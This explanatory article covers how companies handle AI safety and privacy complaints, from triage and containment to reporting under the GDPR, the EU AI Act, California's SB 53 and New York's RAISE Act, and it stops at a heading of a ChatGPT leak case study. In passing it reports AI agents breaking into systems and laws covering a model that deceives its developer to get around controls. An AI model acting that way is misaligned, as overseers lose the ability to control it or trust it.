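# Incident response for AI safety and privacy events: when a complaint becomes a reportable incident

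## What complaints, incidents and reportable incidents are

AI incident response is how a company that builds or runs an AI system learns that the system may have done harm, stops the harm, looks for the cause, fixes it and informs the people and authorities who need to know. The practice comes from computer security, where companies keep teams on call for break-ins and outages. Companies learn about many problems with AI products because somebody writes in. That person may be a user who got a dangerous answer, a customer who saw a stranger's conversation, or someone worried about what a neighbour has been asking a chatbot.

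Every such report counts as a complaint, regardless of who sends it or how. An internal alert is a sign of trouble from the company's own monitoring or staff. An incident is an event the company has decided to handle through its formal response process, with a person in charge and a written record. A reportable incident is one that a law or binding commitment requires the company to report to an authority or to the people affected. Most complaints never become incidents, and many incidents never become reportable. One product often involves two companies. The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use, as when a bank runs a chatbot on a model it rents.

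Two documents describe how incident response should work, and neither binds a private company. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the general method in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, adapts that method to AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Both are mainly about security, so a company has to extend them to handle dangerous answers or dangerous users.

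It is unclear how far established incident response practices apply to AI. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), data leaks already fit these practices, but tampering with a model, or a model acting against its makers' intentions, largely does not. The paper drew on more than 20 experts and ranked response frameworks and playbooks (written steps for common situations) third among the most cost-effective projects in AI security.

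### Three decisions

When a complaint comes in, the company must decide whether it is credible and how serious the matter would be if true, whether to open an incident, and whether it must tell anyone outside the company. People confuse these three decisions because the same facts bear on all of them, but the tests differ. Triage staff judge credibility and severity quickly, often from little more than the complaint itself. The company uses its own written criteria to decide whether to open an incident, which commits people and time. Whether it must tell an authority or the people affected is largely a question of law.

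Confusing incidents with reportable incidents can delay an investigation or end it too soon. Staff who believe that opening an incident means admitting it is reportable will put off opening it. Managers who hear from the lawyers that no statute requires a report may conclude that the event wasn't dangerous and end the investigation. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, may deserve a full investigation even if no one has to be notified.

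Nelson and colleagues separate events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. A cybersecurity incident "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or it breaks or is about to break the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. A leaked chat clearly fits this definition. A user who plans violence with a chatbot arguably fits too, because doing so breaks the chatbot's rules of use. A wrong answer about medicine fits poorly, because nobody broke in, no data leaked and the service was running. CoSAI covers more, listing harmful outputs, biased decisions and gradual loss of accuracy alongside attacks.

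Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that definitions of an incident differ on whether to include harm that nearly happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes it, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development does not. They also found no agreement on whether a recurring fault is one incident or many. A company therefore has to write its own criteria. It would do well to include near misses and to group repeated complaints about one fault under one incident, because the number of complaints is often the first sign of how large the problem is.

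### One complaint from intake to review

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on a developer's model. On a Friday evening, a customer writes to the support address about an answer from the chatbot. The answer was to take her blood thinner twice a day, but the dose on her label is once a day. The answer also mentioned a kidney condition she does not have.

A complaint that points to a possible incident can look like any other complaint about a bad answer in a support queue, so someone who can recognise what it might mean has to read it. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report possible incidents and to take those reports seriously, and CoSAI lists user complaints as an intake channel alongside staff reports and vendor alerts. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found an explicit reporting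 channel in six and no mention of one in the other five, though companies may do more than they publish.

People report a larger share of incidents in generative AI services than in other cloud services. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. People, including Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services and 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors raised the rest. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the share reported by people may have fallen since. But part of the gap will probably last, because monitors detect failed requests and slow responses, and a fluent wrong answer produces neither. In 14.5% of the severe incidents studied, the service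 returned a bad result without any error.

Triage comes next. A reviewer checks that the conversation exists and reads as the customer described it, then estimates how severe and how urgent the matter is. Nelson and colleagues warn against working through incidents in order of arrival and recommend a fixed set of risk factors; CoSAI suggests severity, the number of people within reach of the fault, regulatory exposure and the effect on patients or customers. The subject matters as much as the fault. As Microsoft points out in its guidance on AI incidents, inaccurate medical advice from a model is a different risk from inaccurate trivia from the same model. No common severity scale exists, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A company might write one like this, which is an illustration and not a standard:

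| Level | What puts a complaint there | Example | First human look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone may die or suffer grave injury, or private data are leaking to many people now | Wrong dose of a blood thinner | Within the hour, day or night |
| 2 | Serious harm to a few people, or a fault that may spread | A customer sees another customer's record | Same day |
| 3 | Limited harm that the company can reverse | A chatbot promises a refund that the shop does not offer | Within three days |
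| 4 | Annoyance without a sign of harm | Clumsy or unhelpful answer | Ordinary queue |

The pharmacy complaint contains both a level 1 and a level 2 matter, so the higher level applies, and the on-call lead opens an incident. She does not yet know whether the chatbot was at fault, but she does not need to, because Nelson and colleagues advise applying the criteria to assumptions as well as known facts. If the incident proves unnecessary, a few people will have spent their Friday evening on it.

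Before anyone changes the chatbot, an engineer copies the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model), the customer's messages, the settings, the model version, any documents the chatbot looked up, and the exact wording of its answer. CoSAI puts this copying before containment, which makes sense because some containment measures, such as resetting a chatbot's memory or purging conversation histories, destroy the evidence. The original answer may also never appear again, since a model can give different outputs to identical inputs. These logs contain a lot of private information, and a company that keeps few of them to protect its users will have less to investigate. When a life may be at risk, copying must not delay switching off the chatbot.

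Containment can be narrow or broad. The chain could block questions about doses, put a pharmacist between the chatbot and the customer, restore last month's version of the model, or take the chatbot down. Blocking dose questions would not stop the chatbot from leaking other people's records, so the lead takes it down. Nelson and colleagues suggest setting a time limit for each kind of measure, such as hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one. Somebody also has to phone the customer, who may be about to take a second pill. That call is also containment, although guidance developed for servers and accounts covers it only briefly.

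AI incidents differ most from ordinary IT incidents in how they are investigated. In the traditional method, as Microsoft describes it, responders replay the input, get the same bad output, find the defect, and prove that a fix will keep the problem from returning. With a model, the same input may produce a good output on the next try. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the fault appears in one answer out of 50, independently each time. An engineer who repeats the customer's question 20 times has a 33% chance of seeing the fault, and she needs 149 tries for a 95% chance. Failing to reproduce the fault is therefore weak evidence against a complaint, and 20 good answers after a repair are equally weak evidence that the repair worked.

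Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and misuse as possible causes of unexpected outputs; a worn-out processor, for example, can make a model produce gibberish. Training can also be the cause. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers find the kidney condition in a support chat from last year. The chain had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on old chats, and the model reproduced part of one, including the dose. There is no code defect to patch. For cases like this, CoSAI wants companies to track which user inputs go into training data. Often the cause is less clear, and Microsoft advises companies to design a process that can proceed when investigators have narrowed down the contributing factors but haven't isolated a single defect.

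Investigators must also find out how many other customers received such answers. Nelson and colleagues call the size of an incident one of the hardest things to determine, and a superficial search may let the harm continue elsewhere.

Notification cannot wait until this work is finished, because a legal deadline usually starts when the company becomes aware of the event, not when it finds the cause. Nelson and colleagues distinguish formal notice to regulators and affected people from coordination among those handling the incident, public statements, and warnings shared voluntarily with other organisations. The pharmacy's lawyers and privacy staff now also have to consider the customer with the kidney condition, who has not complained and does not know that anything happened.

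To repair the fault, engineers restore the model from before the fine-tuning, remove personal details from the chats, retrain, test, and bring the service back in stages under closer monitoring. Companies are often tempted to stop after restoring the old model. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, code bugs caused 21.5%, but engineers ended only 7.6% with a code change. They ended 15.2% by rolling back to an earlier version, and in 19.7% the service recovered by itself. A quick rollback is justified while harm continues, but the cause remains, so the incident should stay open until somebody has dealt with it.

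After the incident is resolved, the company reviews it without looking for someone to blame. CoSAI advises doing this within one or two weeks. Nelson and colleagues recommend that responders share important lessons before the review, as they find them, because recovery now often takes weeks or months. If the incident began with a complaint, the reviewers should also search the support queue for earlier messages about the same fault, and find out who read them and what that person did.

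### Who does what, and who can switch the product off

Support staff handle the complaint and stay in contact with the person who sent it. Trust and safety, the team that enforces a product's rules of use, assesses threats and abuse and can suspend an account. Security staff find out whether anyone broke in and look after the logs, while the privacy team traces whose data went where. Lawyers compare the facts with the reporting laws. Model researchers can tell an odd but harmless output from a fault caused by training, and they do any retraining. Communications staff write to customers and answer the press.

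CoSAI offers a sample chart of responsibilities with four roles. The incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and engineers carry out both. Engineers also own the technical investigation. Legal staff are accountable for the company's external statements, and communications staff write them. The chart has no columns for support, trust and safety, or privacy. CoSAI tells companies to adapt the chart, and they need to do so for complaints because the people who read them otherwise have no defined way to alert the incident commander. Companies can fix this by letting any support agent page the on-call lead without asking a manager.

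An organisation needs a named person with the authority to switch a product off at any hour. The support agent who sees the danger usually lacks that authority, and the head of the product, who has it, also has revenue targets and customers who will protest. Nelson and colleagues want the response policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down systems, and note that senior leaders may keep the decision for critical services. Gekker and colleagues list clearly defined authority to take disruptive actions as one of the conditions for an effective response. Leaders who reserve the decision for themselves need a deputy who can be reached at night.

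### When the model belongs to another company

The pharmacy can take down its chatbot but cannot repair the developer's model. CoSAI divides the duties roughly along that line. Developers are responsible for the model's soundness, its safety training, its built-in safeguards and the machines it runs on. Deployers are responsible for the instructions and data they give the model, filters in their own application, compliance and incident detection. The containment measures that Gekker and colleagues describe divide the same way. A deployer can disable the application or cut a compromised connection. A developer can isolate the servers that run the model, revoke access, freeze fine-tuning, roll back to a known safe version or retrain.

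A useful handover contains the evidence that the deployer preserved: the model version, time, system prompt, settings, input, exact output, resulting harm and anything the deployer has already switched off. The deployer should remove personal details before sending it unless the developer needs them. Sidhu and colleagues propose that people reporting to outside bodies mark key entries as known, estimated or unknown. Doing the same in a handover would let the pharmacy write on Friday night instead of waiting until it is sure.

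The developer can compare reports from different deployers, which no single deployer can do. If three other customers have reported strange answers since Tuesday's update, the pharmacy's fine-tuning is probably not the whole explanation. Nelson and colleagues note that service providers in general can connect events across customers and warn the rest. They recommend that contracts set out in advance how information flows and who may act on whose behalf. Without such terms, CoSAI wrote in a May 2026 post on shared responsibility, "the finger-pointing starts almost immediately". Complaints can also reach the wrong team within a single company. Chen and colleagues found that 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported at Microsoft had to move from one team to another, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors raised, partly because a monitor's ticket includes the name of the failing service,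 unlike a customer's letter.

### What a triage filter costs

A large AI company cannot have a specialist read every complaint, so software or junior staff filter them first. Suppose a company receives 100,000 complaints a month, of which 20 are grave, and its filter catches 90% of the grave ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then receive 18 grave complaints and about 1,000 others, so less than 2% of what they see would be grave. A reviewer who reads 50 complaints a day would see about one grave complaint a day.

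The company can move the threshold. The table assumes ten minutes per review, and its figures are invented as well.

| Filter | Grave complaints caught | Grave complaints missed | Others flagged | Grave share of the queue | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight: catches 70%, flags 0.1% of the rest | 14 | 6 | 100 | 12% | 19 hours |
| Middle: catches 90%, flags 1% | 18 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 170 hours |
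| Loose: catches 95%, flags 5% | 19 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.4% | 840 hours |

Loosening the middle filter finds one more grave complaint each month but adds about 670 hours of reading, the work of roughly four people. Tightening it saves 150 hours but misses four more grave complaints. Whether the extra staff are worth paying for depends on what counts as a grave complaint; they are if it means a preventable death.

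These results arise because grave complaints are rare. Write *p* for the share of all complaints that are grave, *s* for the share of grave ones that the filter catches and *f* for the share of the rest that it wrongly flags. The grave share of the queue is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *p* at 0.0002, a filter that caught every grave complaint but still flagged 1% of the rest would raise that share only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Halving the false flags instead would raise it to 3.5%. Reviewers who read 55 harmless complaints for each grave one also begin to skim, which security teams call alert fatigue. Sidhu and colleagues accept rules that merge and rank alerts to reduce the load, provided that no rule can hide an alert in a high-severity category. Applied to complaints, that would mean sending any that mention a death, a weapon or a child at risk straight to a person, whatever score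 the filter gives them.

The misses are hard to count. If the company rereads 1,000 of the roughly 99,000 complaints that the middle filter set aside, it has about a 2% chance of finding either of the two grave ones. A second complaint about the same danger helps less than one would hope, because a frightened person who did not use the words that trigger the filter will probably not use them the next time either. With a 90% catch rate, the chance of missing both complaints would be 1% only if the two tries were independent. The company can avoid this problem by flagging anyone who writes twice about the same danger, whatever the wording.

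## Which incidents the law requires companies to report, and how fast

Several laws require companies to report AI incidents. Which ones apply depends on whether personal data was exposed, what the AI system is for, how much computing power was used to train the model, and how much harm followed. One complaint can fall under several laws, each with its own deadline and authority, and many serious complaints fall under none.

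Most of the rules are European. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data, whether or not AI is involved. The AI Act sets separate reporting duties for providers of high-risk systems and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, including the models behind the best-known chatbots. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

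| Rule | Who reports | What counts | What starts the deadline | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33 | The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| GDPR Article 34 | The controller | A personal data breach that probably puts people at high risk | No fixed moment | Without undue delay | The people affected |
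| AI Act Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of rules that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | A likely causal link or, at the latest, awareness of the incident | Immediately, and within 15 days at most; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, or the EU's AI Office |
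| AI Act Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority |
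| RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, also the police or a safety agency |

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, does. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that has not signed must still report, but it has to decide for itself what counts as undue delay.

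The two American laws set a much higher threshold for reporting. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. New York copied this list almost word for word, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in particular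 ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

Very few complaints from the public will meet that test. If a chatbot talks one person out of taking an essential medicine and he dies, the death is almost certainly not a critical safety incident in either state.

### What is in force in December 2026

Two EU packages share the name Digital Omnibus. One amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The other would amend the GDPR and is still a proposal.

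The AI package postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the text that the Council of the EU (2026) adopted with the European Parliament, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 is not among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

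The duty probably has little practical effect yet. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus also sets the machinery sector's equivalent of Article 73 to start in August 2028, together with the high-risk rules, which suggests that lawmakers see the reporting duty and those rules as a unit. A cautious provider might still report in the meantime. Even after the new dates, the Act won't apply to most systems already on the market until somebody significantly changes their design.

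The package also changed who receives some reports. If the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the system's provider will report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. The same applies to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, if the only reason for AI Office oversight would be that the same company or group developed the model and the system.

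National authorities are not ready either. By the summer of 2026, only a handful of member states had told the Commission whom to contact, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission had also not finished its Article 73 guidance, which was due in August 2025, though it consulted on a draft that September. It published a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025.

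The GDPR deadline is still 72 hours. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring a report only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. The Council, which represents the member states, backed both changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament has agreed its own position. The law firm White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make very little difference for most companies, because first reports contain little detail anyway. The higher threshold matters more, because companies would no longer have to report whole classes of small leaks to the authorities.

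SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definition of a critical safety incident appears unchanged in early December, but that may not last. In August OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Both followed break-ins by AI agents, including one by OpenAI's agents that SB 53 did not cover, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The RAISE Act applies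 from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law.

### When a company becomes aware

Most of these deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, which data protection authorities place before the end of the company's own checks. The European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, said in its 2023 guidelines that a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a tip from outside, the controller may investigate briefly before it counts as aware. But if the person who writes in supplies clear evidence, such as a stranger's data that she received by mistake, the Board says there is no doubt that the controller is aware.

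Not having read a complaint is a poor defence, because the guidelines call for controllers to have procedures for detecting breaches and passing them to the right people. A controller would also have to explain why it left a complaint untouched for a week.

Many AI products also involve a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. The processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the Board treats the controller as aware once the processor has told it. If a complaint goes to the software company instead of the hospital, the hospital's 72-hour reporting period may therefore start later, but the software company breaks the law if it unduly delays telling the hospital.

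Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The Act does not explain when the deployer's awareness counts. Read strictly, it could mean that a developer's deadline starts when a hospital using its system learns of an incident, even if the developer has heard nothing. Once the high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, which should shorten the delay before the provider finds out. Until then, providers would be wise to put the same duty into their contracts.

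In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot gain time by declining to reach a conclusion. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the period began.

The company's best protection is a log that records when each complaint arrived, who first read it, and when somebody confirmed the facts. It can then plan its reporting around the earliest of those times and argue for a later one if it has to. It should also assume that the authority may hear about the incident from someone else. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected infringement, and the Omnibus lets the AI Office use its powers in response to such a complaint before it has opened an investigation.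 Since November 2025, the AI Office has also run an online whistleblower tool for people inside or close to AI companies. California's reporting system is open to the public as well as to developers.

### When the AI system counts as the cause

Under Article 73, the provider has to form a view on cause, because a serious incident is one in which an AI system's failure "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms. A controller reporting a data breach does not have to show what the AI system contributed.

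The provider must report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link to its AI system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes that an incident caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The incident can cause harm indirectly, through a person's decision. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers. The draft excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use, but it includes misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider could surely foresee that a patient might follow a medical chatbot's advice without asking a doctor.

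The draft is less clear about how likely the link has to be. One awkward sentence seems to equate reasonable likelihood with "more probable", which would mean better than even odds. If a patient had a stroke after stopping a blood thinner on a chatbot's advice, and her doctors thought there was a 30% chance she would have avoided it if she had kept taking the drug, a lawyer could argue for or against reporting. The draft describes the rule as an early warning system, and that purpose favours reporting.

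Failing to reproduce the bad answer does not rule out a link, so the provider should rely on the preserved log of the original answer.

Under the draft, serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, hospitalization, lasting or temporary loss of a bodily function, and treatment to prevent any of these. For fundamental rights, the draft covers only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, which is a stricter standard than the Act's wording suggests. A recruitment system that rejects people because of their ethnicity would qualify, but a single leaked conversation would not.

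### First reports, later reports and near misses

All of these laws let companies report before they have finished investigating. Under the GDPR, the controller must describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and its response, but it may supply this information in phases. If it notifies the regulator after the 72-hour deadline, it must explain the delay. Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows an incomplete initial report, followed by a complete one. California and New York allow developers to amend their reports when they learn more but do not require them to.

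The Code of Practice has the most complete schedule. A signatory sends an initial report within the 2-, 5-, 10- or 15-day deadline. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

After reporting an incident, a provider under Article 73 must investigate it without spoiling the evidence. It must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates, changed settings, overwritten training data and edited logs as examples. Retraining a faulty model to fix it could therefore break the law if the authority has not been informed first. Switching the product off and copying everything before making changes avoids most of this problem.

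None of these regimes sets a separate deadline for reporting near misses, though SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a similar case, a deceptive model that has not yet hurt anyone. Signatories to the Code have to consider near misses when they identify a model's risks, and a near miss can oblige them to update the safety report on that model that they file with the AI Office. When a serious incident happens, the signatory's report should include any connected pattern from its monitoring, including data on near misses. Signatories therefore have to keep records of near misses, even though they need not report each one as it happens.

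### A patient's complaint, hour by hour

Suppose a software company has built an AI assistant for an EU hospital on a large developer's general-purpose model. At 09:00 on Monday the 1st, a patient writes to the assistant's support address to say that another patient's messages appeared in her chat and that she has stopped taking a heart medicine on the assistant's advice. A support agent reads her message at 10:00 on Tuesday, and an engineer confirms the leak from the logs at 15:00 on Wednesday.

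Somebody should phone the patient on Tuesday and put her in touch with a doctor, but none of the reporting rules in the table requires this.

The GDPR clearly applies. The hospital is the controller and has to notify the data protection authority. It probably also has to tell the other patient, since a stranger now knows about an illness. The deadline depends on when the hospital became aware:

| Awareness begins | GDPR now (72 hours) | GDPR if the 96-hour proposal passes | AI Act or Code, had the complaint also reported a hospital stay (15 days) |
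|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00, complaint arrives | Thursday the 4th, 09:00 | Friday the 5th, 09:00 | Tuesday the 16th |
| Tuesday 10:00, agent reads it | Friday the 5th, 10:00 | Saturday the 6th, 10:00 | Wednesday the 17th |
| Wednesday 15:00, engineer confirms the leak | Saturday the 6th, 15:00 | Sunday the 7th, 15:00 | Thursday the 18th |

If the patient attached a screenshot of the other patient's messages, the hospital had clear evidence when the agent opened her complaint, and Friday is the latest deadline it could comfortably defend. If she wrote only that she had seen "someone else's stuff", the hospital could reasonably take a day to check and could argue for a Saturday deadline. An authority might insist on Thursday if nobody at the hospital was reading complaints on Monday. The safe course is to notify by Thursday morning. By then the hospital can report that at least one patient's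 messages reached another patient, that it has switched the assistant off, and that it does not yet know the cause or how many people the fault affected.

An assistant that advises on medicines is probably a medical device, so the AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to it before August 2028. Even then, Article 73 will require its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because harm to patients is reported through the separate system for medical devices. If the assistant is not a medical device, it may not be high-risk.

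Article 55 already applies to the model's developer. Suppose the patient collapses on Friday the 5th and the developer learns on Monday the 8th that its model's advice was involved. If the developer has signed the Code, it must report by the 23rd, or by the 18th if she has died. The developer would be unlikely to learn of the model's involvement unless the hospital or the software company told it. If the software company's code had given the model the wrong patient's messages, the developer might also dispute that its model was the cause. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to harm to a single patient from bad advice.

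Based on the facts known on Wednesday, the hospital has a firm deadline for reporting the leak. The advice to stop a heart medicine is more dangerous, but unless the rules for medical devices apply, no one has to report it until it has harmed the patient.

### What a stress test of the triggers missed

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, studied how such gaps arise. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on AI law and on reporting rules in health, finance and other fields. They applied the criteria to ten documented incidents to find at which step each would trigger a response and on what evidence, then varied the facts to see what would change the outcome. They compared the results with the regulations as of April 2026.

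Five incidents led to full escalation, two to a lesser alert and three to no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. They excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and a military targeting system because it fell outside the scope of existing rules. They also excluded a case in which a company allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a violent user. In that case, AI could have revealed the danger but did not cause the harm.

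Harm that builds up from many small events was harder to handle. Sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots reached full escalation only because the criteria group incidents with a common cause. Neither case reached the required severity, level 4, in any single category of harm, but the paper reports that both passed on their combined severity. The outcome therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement as much as on the written scale.

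The paper tested its criteria on only ten cases, and its conclusions about the AI Act and SB 53 come from comparing the texts, but those conclusions are still hard to dismiss. Both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. A developer can see that a model has helped someone with a weapon, but it usually cannot see what the person did next. SB 53 defines catastrophe by "a single incident", with no provision for adding up related ones. Neither law suits continuous harm, because there is no particular day on which it becomes an incident. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

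Patterns that span several companies are the hardest to detect, because each company sees only its own complaints. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten companies each normally receive two complaints a month about chatbots encouraging people to stop their medicine, and that the true rate then doubles at all ten. If complaints arrive independently and a company investigates when it gets six or more in a month, each company has only a 21% chance of noticing in any given month. An authority that pooled all the complaints and investigated at 31 or more would have a 94% chance, with slightly fewer false alarms than a single company. At least one of the ten companies would probably get six or more complaints by chance, but it could not tell that the others had the same problem.

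However low a law sets each company's reporting threshold, it cannot solve this unless somebody compares reports across companies. The EU's rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms partly address the problem by requiring each firm to add together incidents that share a root cause. For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators set a normal range and require a report when the rate rises above it. Regulators would first need common definitions, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping kinds of psychological harm in different ways. Even pooled data from AI companies would miss some patterns. The study describes a Russian influence campaign that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered, and that no developer could have seen in its own logs.

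### How low to set the threshold

The strongest argument for broad thresholds is that developers see the danger first and have the least reason to report it. If the law waits for confirmed harm, the authority learns of a dangerous fault only after it has hurt someone, and other companies can't learn from the mistake before they repeat it. Aviation regulators require investigation of near misses for this reason. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out SB 53, that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The agent break-ins support their point, because the law was written for catastrophes and did not cover some of the most alarming AI incidents of its first year.

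Regulators have practical reasons to keep reporting thresholds narrow. The Commission's draft guidance warns that, without a filter, authorities could receive a flow of reports that need no action. Like a support team, a regulator's staff can miss grave reports among trivial ones. Reporting also takes company staff away from fixing the fault, since one leak can require separate reports to a data protection authority, a market surveillance authority and a cybersecurity agency. The Council's proposal for a single entry point in each member state would reduce this duplication without reducing what gets reported.

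Companies also worry about incriminating themselves, because a prompt and honest report may give an authority the evidence for a fine or a victim's lawyer the basis for a claim. In New York, the office that receives reports may share them with the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. A company facing such penalties will want to describe an incident as narrowly as it can, but if it hides the incident, it risks a penalty for failing to report it. Germany partly addresses this problem in data protection by barring authorities from using a breach notification to fine the company that made it, unless the company consents.

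That suggests setting a low threshold for a short, confidential first report and a higher one for a full investigation and public notice. A first report takes little work if the authority accepts a page of known facts, and protection like Germany's would make companies less afraid to send one. The authority would still need enough staff to read every report and compare reports across companies. Otherwise, lowering the threshold would mostly mean that complaints go unread at the regulator instead of at the company.

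## ChatGPT users who saw other people's chat titles, March 2023

A complaint is easiest to recognise as an incident when a user can see another user's data. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their sidebar instead of their own. OpenAI took the service offline the same day, fixed the fault, and reported the leak to a European authority within the 72 hours allowed by the GDPR. Italy later fined the company, partly for notifying the wrong authority. A court annulled the fine in 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the notification rule.

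### From the first report to the shutdown

The leak began at 1 a.m. Pacific time with a change to OpenAI's servers, according to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, published that Friday. A user reported something odd at 7:50 a.m., according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, the decision on the case by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. The exposure ended at about 10 a.m. Strangers' data was therefore visible for almost seven hours before the report and about two hours after it.

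Automated monitoring could easily have missed this leak. The fault usually produced an ordinary server error, and the user had to try again, so a rise in errors would have looked like an overloaded service. Most of the day's complaints also suggested an outage. TechRadar's *When ChatGPT went down it might have taken your credit card details* mentions more than 1,000 reports from people who had trouble opening or using the chatbot. A support team that sorted complaints by volume would have classified the whole event as downtime, although the few messages about strangers' chats were far more serious.

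### How one user's data reached another

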